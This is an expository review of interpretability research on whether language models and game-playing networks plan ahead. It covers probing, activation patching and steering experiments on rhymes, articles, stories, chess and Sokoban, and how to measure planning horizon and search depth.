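Ordinary training can teach a model to pre-cache, which means preparing hidden states for use at later tokens. Later tokens draw on earlier hidden states, so training on an error at a later token also changes how the model computes the earlier states. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect with a method they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use its earlier hidden states, but it never learns to pre-cache.

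The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally has to add up the sines of multiples of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives is easier than computing ten at once. Ordinary models learned to do this even when they needed the sum only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never used. Their error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but it isn't planning, because the model doesn't choose its current output to make a later one possible.

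On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 had an average loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. The myopic model therefore gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model that couldn't use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of using those states came from breadcrumbs. The benefit of pre-caching grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and it may be greater in today's much larger models.

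Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under normal training and 3.29 under myopic training. Their method blocks more of what the attention layers can learn, which may explain part of the difference.

They then removed individual features (directions in the hidden state that often correspond to recognizable concepts) from Google's Gemma 2 and compared the effects on the next token with the effects on later ones. Features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to predictions several tokens ahead than features that mattered for the next token. A probe's success may therefore mostly reflect breadcrumbs, even in a model that does prepare for later tokens.

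### Predicting properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a math problem;
- which animal the model would introduce into a story;
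- which multiple-choice answer it would give after an explanation;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether it would judge a statement's truth correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the versions from before instruction training. The probes beat random guessing on the last four properties, and their predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the actual numbers. The probes also worked to some extent on new datasets. For example, a probe trained on grade-school math problems could still predict the number of steps on harder ones. When asked to estimate the length of their responses, the models did much worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the response as soon as they read the prompt.

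Random guessing is too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. A request for a history of Rome will get a longer response than a question about its founding date, and a predictor could learn this from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so the prompt fully determined every response. A second copy of the model could have reproduced each response from the prompt and so predicted the first four properties perfectly. The last two also depend on what the correct answers are, which the copy might not know. A more useful test would check whether the future is easier to predict from the hidden states than from the text.

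Some later work uses stricter baselines. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes a program, whether the program will work. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the probe has to beat a predictor that uses only the length.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared probes with predictors that read the whole text. They had four open models write 500 stories each, and another model marked the main events. Each event could involve a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. At the end of an event, a probe had to predict which kinds of change later events would involve. The scores below are for the next event and run from 0 to 1:

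| Model | Using only how common each kind is | Better of the two main text predictors | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The two main text predictors used the whole story so far. On the next event, the better of them achieved between 57% and 81% of the probe's advantage over the simplest baseline. For every model except Gemma, a predictor that used only the most recent text did better than both, but not as well as the probe. For later events, the probes beat the simplest baseline up to at least four events ahead, but never clearly beat both main text predictors. A better text predictor might match the probes even on the next event.

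### Looking ahead during a chain of thought

Xu and colleagues studied models that reason in writing. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the hidden state H at one token, adds a learned vector for the distance δ, compresses the result to 256 numbers and expands it again:

H̃ = GeLU((H + Emb(δ))A)B

Here A and B are tables of learned weights, and GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. The model's own output layer then converts H̃ into token probabilities. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

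They used 12 tasks, ranging from common-sense questions to competition mathematics and artificial puzzles. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was shorter and more regular, so they treat its results as an upper limit on how far ahead a model looks in these tasks.

For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy declined for later tokens, especially on factual questions. It stayed higher on Parity, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times, and on Cycle, which asks whether two points lie on the same loop. But the model's reasoning on these puzzles follows a regular pattern, so its later tokens are easy to predict, much like those of a model counting in twos.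 Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, particularly on the puzzles.

The final answer to Parity is a better test because the pattern doesn't give it away. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51% for both models, barely above chance. Right after the last digit, the probability jumped to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. The whole list of digits was in the prompt, so the models could have worked out the answer earlier. Apparently they didn't, even one step ahead, though it's possible that they did and the probe couldn't detect it.

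On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without a chain of thought, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer. The researchers could still use them to decide when to skip the reasoning. When the probe was confident after the first few tokens, they had Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer immediately. This happened on 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the general-knowledge ones, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

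The probe's success at predicting reasoning length may reflect the size of the prompt rather than a plan. Its predictions were good on Parity, where a longer list takes longer to count, but poor on Cycle, where the length depends on the path between the two points and not on prompt size. Similar cues may account for some of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length and reasoning steps.

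### Measuring a horizon with mutual information

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured mutual information instead. This is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of values a and b. Here p(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities.

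Suppose A summarizes a model's hidden states over the prompt and B summarizes the state from which it picks a later word. Each has two equally common values, and they match 80% of the time:

| | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 40% | 10% |
| A = 2 | 10% | 40% |

If A and B were unrelated, every cell would be 25%. The mutual information is therefore

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits.

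The mutual information between A and B would be 1 bit if they always matched and 0 if they were unrelated. If they matched only 64% of the time for a word further ahead, it would be about 0.06 bits. The horizon depends on how quickly the mutual information falls with distance.

Real hidden states contain so many numbers that the same combination almost never occurs twice, so counting matches directly is impossible. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress them. Its encoder converts a block of hidden states into a short list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest entry in a fixed set of codes. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden states from that code, so the codes tend to preserve important differences. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together.

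They applied this method to small language models they had trained from scratch. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and the code for a later token fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path-finding puzzles, it stayed much higher. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second than about the first. This would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal, as models seem to do on star graphs.

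The method can also test whether a model represents correct answers that it doesn't give. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When a model wrote one of the correct paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. They then divided the first amount by the second:

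| Training | Path length, including start and goal | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 4 nodes | 7.6 | 92% |
| Multi-token prediction | 4 nodes | 6.3 | 88% |
| Next-token prediction | 6 nodes | 1.5 | 60% |
| Multi-token prediction | 6 nodes | 1.8 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models represented more about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This doesn't show that they compared the two correct paths before choosing, because a model that traced every route back from the goal would find both and could then pick one without comparing them.

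Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Its value depends on how many codes they allow and what the compression discards, so they compare values only within an experiment. Mutual information also can't show that one state influenced another, because the hidden states over the prompt and those at later tokens both depend on the prompt's text and could share information for that reason alone.

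### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a hidden state contains more information about the future than the text does, the model may not use that information. Ma and Rui found strong probe results for rhymes in several large models, but altering the hidden state at the end of the first line hardly changed the second line in those models. Jung and colleagues tried to change the events in stories by pushing hidden states in the direction their probe had identified. This worked in OLMo but not in a small pilot with Gemma, although Gemma had the best probe results.

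Hanna and Ameisen tested Dong and colleagues' claim about animals in stories. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the model's internal states at the end of the prompt. The probe worked about as well on Llama-3-8B as Dong and colleagues had reported, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Scores were close to 0.6 for two Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the other models.

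They then paired prompts that led to different animals. While the model continued one story, they replaced the hidden states at the last token of its prompt, in every layer, with those from the other prompt. If those states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other story's animal. It switched less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and more than 70% of the time the animal stayed the same.

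The text before the animal's name also showed little sign of preparation. One continuation included "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", where the words before "fox" could also have described a cat. Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model had no need to choose the fox before it reached that word.

This is good evidence that the probe didn't find a plan that controlled the story, but it doesn't rule one out. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both teams tested, responded to the replacement more than the others did. Hanna and Ameisen also note that if several features determine the animal, researchers would have to change all of them. Some of those features could be at earlier tokens, which the replacement didn't change and the model could still read.

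Dong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. But in their original paper, they acknowledge that probing can't show whether these representations influence what the model writes, and they name this as a main question for future research.

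## Changing internal states to test for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen swapped hidden states between story prompts to test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. Similar experiments on rhymes and articles have found some planning, though their results conflict on how much. The clearest results come from networks that play chess and Sokoban.

### Two conditions for latent planning

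Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning only if its internal representation of a later word or concept meets two conditions. Suppose the text so far has n tokens.

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the planned word at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

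Requiring k to be greater than 1 rules out the next token, which any language model has to predict. The second condition rules out cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so it didn't choose "is" to lead up to "Austin".

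The second condition is harder to test. Almost any disturbance to a hidden state can change the next few words, so researchers also have to check that the new words suit the new target.

### Features, transcoders and steering

To change a plan without disturbing everything else, researchers first have to find it. One tool is a transcoder, an extra network that learns to imitate the part of a layer that processes information at a single token. It converts that part's input, h, into a long list of feature activations, z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the output:

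z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

The W and b terms are learned numbers, and f is a simple function. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If those texts are all about accountants, researchers call it an "accountant" feature. They can then set the feature to zero, make it negative, strengthen it, or inject a feature from another text, and let the model continue writing.

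A transcoder misses some of what the layer does, and it doesn't explain the model's attention. Researchers therefore use it to form a hypothesis, which they then test on the model itself.

Two other methods don't need an extra network. In steering, researchers add a direction to a hidden state, often the average difference between the hidden states from two kinds of prompt. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with the one from a different prompt, as in the swap between stories.

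### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "rabbit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. They started from the word "rabbit" and traced which earlier features had contributed to it. Many of the important ones were active at the newline token, before the second line began. The process seems to work like this:

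1. The end of "grab it" activates features for rhyming sounds such as "it" and "eet".
2. At the newline, these activate features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make the model output "rabbit".

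When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. Both the final word and the words before it therefore depended on those features.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tested where the plan was. The intervention suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. It affected the final word only when applied at the newline at the end of the poem's first line.

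Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into the model's internal state on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without an injection the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither line rhymes, but both lead naturally to their last word. Other lines were less natural, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

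Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of planning than injecting "green", because suppression removes a word the model had selected itself, whereas injection only shows that the model can write toward a word researchers force on it. But the detailed suppression results come from only a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The study therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but doesn't establish how often it does.

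### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and began with much simpler sentences.

One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first. To choose "an" because "accountant" comes next, it must already represent "accountant". In another task, the prompt describes 5 dogs, 4 of which leave, and the model has to write "is" rather than "are" because the next word will be "1".

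All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. On the dog problems, models could work out the right number and still write "there are 1 dog", so the smaller models' errors didn't always come from failing to work out the answer.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. They activated features that favor "an", as well as others that favor the word "accountant" itself. Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features in two ways:

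- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. This made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a".
- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied its planning features by five. This made "an" much more likely when it was correct, but again hardly affected "a".

The difference makes sense because "a" is far more common in English than "an". A model can write "a" by default and needs a plan only to write "an". Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

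Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely simply because the two words often appear together. They boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when those features could change, so much of it must pass through the features for choosing an article. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1", where the model also seemed to plan.

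Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Far fewer planning features were active when these models wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". They seem to have the mechanism but not to activate it reliably. Results were weaker for a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la".

These experiments satisfy both conditions, but the planned word is only two tokens away.

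### Weak planning in Qwen-3's couplets

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model wrote a second line with a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time.

Its usual method was closer to improvisation than to the planning Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", starting the line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that indicate a line of poetry is about to end became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it needed to match.

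Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyming sound by −3 and added features for another sound at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, given that they rhymed only about 60% of the time before this change.

To test for backward planning, they compared the original second line with the one the model wrote under steering. They removed the last word from both lines and had the steered model supply it. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after that line than after the original. It did about equally well with both.

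The larger models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had active features for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated features like these during ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The results depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

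### A simpler test on 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, avoided transcoders so that they could test more models. They collected lines that ended in ten rhyming sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ain". To steer a model from one sound to another, they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new sound − average state for the original sound)

and added it to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They applied this to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

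Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all of the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the first line ended in "brick" and the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick", for example, they would give it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and check whether the word it added rhymed with "brick". Every model produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier part of the line must have contained some hint of the ending. The same was true of lines written under steering. When steered toward "-ain", for instance, Gemma 2 9B favored "sun and rain" over "every trick".

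Some of the hints may come from meaning rather than from planning a sound. Words that rhyme with "light" include "night" and "bright", so an average over lines with that rhyme may also carry some of those words' meaning. Steering toward "-ight" could then make a model write about light and darkness, which would make "light" or "night" easier to guess.

Maar and colleagues found similar effects in question answering. They used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and steered the models at the question mark from one answer toward the other. All 23 models shifted between "an" and "a" to match the new noun before writing it. This supports Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion that models can choose an article to fit a later noun, but the effect appeared in much smaller models. One likely reason is that steering supplies a strong representation of the noun, so a small model doesn't have to form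 one.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

If a model plans its second line in advance, its hidden states at the newline should affect the rhyme, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ma and Rui tested this in 14 open models. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced hidden states from one run with those from the other and checked which word the second line rhymed with.

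| Model | Switched rhyme when they replaced the states at the last word | Switched rhyme when they replaced the states at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced the states one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, and the newline mattered instead from around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the newline peaked at 63%, but the plausible range is wide (48–78%) because they used only five pairs of lines.

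They traced this handoff to five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. When they changed only the rhyme information that these heads carried to the newline, the rhyme switched 57% of the time, nearly as often as when they replaced the whole hidden state there. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Probes may have detected the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models because the newline token attends to the word before it. The token would then carry information about that word's sound, whether or not the model later uses it.

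Replacing the states at the last word doesn't show that a model planned. In four of Ma and Rui's five examples, the replacement was at layer 2 or earlier, where the hidden state still mostly represents the word itself, so it is much like editing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt. A model that generates its line without a plan and uses the earlier word to pick a rhyme only at the end would also change its rhyme.

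### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Ma and Rui tested only whether the final rhyme changed, which is Hanna and Ameisen's first condition. The other studies also looked for preparation in the words before the rhyme, and reached different conclusions.

| Study | Models | Did the change affect the rhyme? | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the newline | Yes, in the examples they show |
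| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Yes, in the larger models | Very little |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes, at the last word | Yes, more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Yes, but at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

The sharpest conflict is over Qwen-3, where Maar and colleagues found backward planning and Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any. Differences between their tests could explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering before having the model complete the second line, so the model could infer the rhyme only from the words already in that line. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, and strong steering may have made the model end on the new rhyme however the line began. Their test could therefore miss slight preparation that Maar and colleagues' test would detect.

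Both results would make sense if Qwen-3 prepares only the last few words. A phrase such as "in the" makes "night" easier to guess, even if the model did not plan an ending at the start of the line. Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

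The results for the newline are more consistent. Like Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma-3-27B. They found the same in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't be why, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either model and doesn't use the newline. Nobody has yet explained what is different about these Gemma models.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Claude experiment on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, by injecting rhyme features at each token in turn. The effect depended heavily on the location. In one Gemma example, injecting "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt. The prompt already included all of the last line except its final word, so the model had only to choose the next word.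 The first version of the paper still called this token the planning site. In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the paper and reported that injecting at the newline has no effect in either model.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found no effect at the newline in any of the open models it tested. It notes that searching for features that write a rhyme word would miss a plan stored in some other form. In Jacopin's experiments, six methods that worked directly on hidden states, including a form of steering, failed to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, but Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes even in models with 1 billion parameters. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

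### Look-ahead in a chess network

Game-playing networks are easier to test because researchers know the rules and can often calculate the best line of play. Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a conventional search, but the researchers switched the search off, so the network had to choose each move in one forward pass through its 15 layers.

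The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Unlike in a language model, every token can use information from every other token. To avoid puzzles with an obvious answer, Jenner and colleagues gave the network 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the hidden state at one square with the state from the altered board. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, for example, the squares where this replacement affects the output most should include h4, where White's rook gives mate on the third ply.

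They found that replacing the state at the third-ply square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a reduction of 1.88 would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

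They also found an attention head that carries information from the third-ply square back to the first-ply square. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. If the third ply was a rook move, for example, blocking the rook heads from using information at the rook's destination often made the network much less likely to find the right first move. The network therefore seems to compute what the rook would do after reaching that square.

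Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with about a 50% chance of being chosen. Disrupting the network's internal state for the square of one line's third ply often made the network more likely to start the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two lines by where they lead.

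Cruz also tested moves further ahead. The fifth ply had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but the seventh was close to the limit. The effects depended on the pattern of moves, such as whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and some attention heads mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz therefore couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

There is also a gap in the evidence about the opponent's moves. Probes can find information about these moves (the second and fourth plies), but changing the states at their squares has little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

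### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) translated Leela's hidden states at each layer into a choice of move. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

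When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead appeared to work normally. The correct moves usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favor safer play. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 it had previously solved.

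Measuring depth from behavior can underestimate it. If Leela misses a mate in two, someone who sees only its moves will conclude that it didn't look far enough ahead, but it may have found the mate and then rejected it.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move would do. The network plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and it keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

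Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board.

To test whether the agent acted on these routes, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

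| Layer they changed | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way | The same with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% | 34% and 32% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% | 30% and 31% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% | 28% and 4% |

Some of this effect may come from changing the agent's first step onto the long route, which doesn't require looking ahead. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the predicted route also changed.

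The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from watching them develop. In some levels, the agent first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that would. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, its plans became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the same point that the probes first detected clear plans.

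Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some parts of the network's internal state each represent pushing a box in one direction. The learned connections between them encode how a push changes the box's position, so the network can extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, the network uses a form of backtracking, a basic operation in search programs. Negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

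### Horizon in text and depth in games

The experiments on language models mostly measure the planning horizon, which is two tokens for "an accountant" and seven words for the rabbit couplet. In both cases, the model adjusts the words before a single target, with little sign of search.

These horizons are also specific to particular tasks, so a model that prepares a rhyme seven words ahead may not plan that far ahead in anything else. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and rhymes. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to question answering.

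The chess experiments come closer to measuring search depth, because the third ply is possible only after the first two. The causal evidence is strong for three plies, reasonable for five and weak for seven. There is also some evidence that the network compares two lines. The Sokoban network is the best example of search, since it extends routes, drops those that fail and improves its plan when given more time. But the interventions on it tested whether it would switch routes, not how many moves ahead it searches.

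Neither result carries over directly to language models. Leela's network learned to imitate moves chosen by a search program, and the Sokoban network learned by playing a game that punishes shortsighted moves. Both networks also store information about each square at a fixed place in their internal state, so researchers know where to look for a future move, but sentences have no such fixed layout. To measure search depth in a language model in the same way, researchers would need a task in which each choice depends on the one before. They would then have to find the model's representation of a later choice, change it, and see whether the model's first choice changes.

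## Whether a model's own depth can be separated from its scaffold

Suppose a researcher wants to say that one model plans six steps ahead and another only three, whatever software they run in. The claim depends on four premises:

- A model's weights compute something definite, whatever software surrounds them.
- On tasks with a known structure, that computation has a depth.
- Tests of the model's internal states can detect this depth.
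- The result predicts how the model behaves on other tasks and in other scaffolds.

If the last premise fails, the figure may still be accurate, but it describes only the test that produced it.

### A fixed function with changing inputs

Skeptics can object to the first premise on the grounds that weights do nothing by themselves. Someone has to write a prompt and decide how to pick tokens and when to stop, and each choice changes what the model computes. GPT-5.4 passed path-finding puzzles five steps deep with instructions alone and seven steps deep with three examples in the prompt, so it has no single depth even without a scaffold.

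Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe text generation in a way that partly answers this. If M is one run of the model and Sₖ is the text after k new tokens, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. M is a fixed function, provided that the random number used to pick the token counts as part of the input. A scaffold can change the text but not M. The model therefore has a definite depth for any given prompt, and the best result over many prompts is a lower bound on what the weights can do.

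Much of an agent's behavior also comes from the weights, even in an elaborate scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 points where an agent received a sign that something had gone wrong, such as a failed command. At 180 of them, the model started the response without a prompt from the scaffold.

### The puzzle's depth and the computation's depth

A puzzle's depth can differ from the depth of the computation that solves it. The six-layer transformer that looked 20 steps ahead needed only about five rounds of merging, so 20 is a better description of the puzzle's depth than of the model's.

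Separating a model's own depth from its scaffold is a problem of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and warns that scientific claims can be poorly supported when tasks are only weakly linked to the abilities they are supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes borrowing formal models from psychology, where researchers also infer traits such as personality from noisy tests. Adding benchmarks reduces random noise but doesn't correct for a shortcut that all of them allow.

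The second premise holds if researchers make a weaker claim. When a model reliably solves new star graphs, researchers know how far away the information it used was. That distance is well defined whatever method the model used, but it doesn't show how many operations the model needed. To learn about search, researchers would need puzzles that fork in both directions, so that tracing back from the goal also requires choices.

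### Reading a plan without being able to change it

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid toward a goal square and was given the whole grid as text. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal states. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to work out the next.

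Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best decoder predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time and all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%, but this baseline is weak because routes often continue in the same direction for several moves. If the decoder were solving the maze by itself, larger decoders should have done better, but they didn't consistently do so.

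After the model had reasoned in writing, the decoder got the first move right 66% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Written reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the longer plan harder to decode, so the measured horizon depends on when researchers run the decoder.

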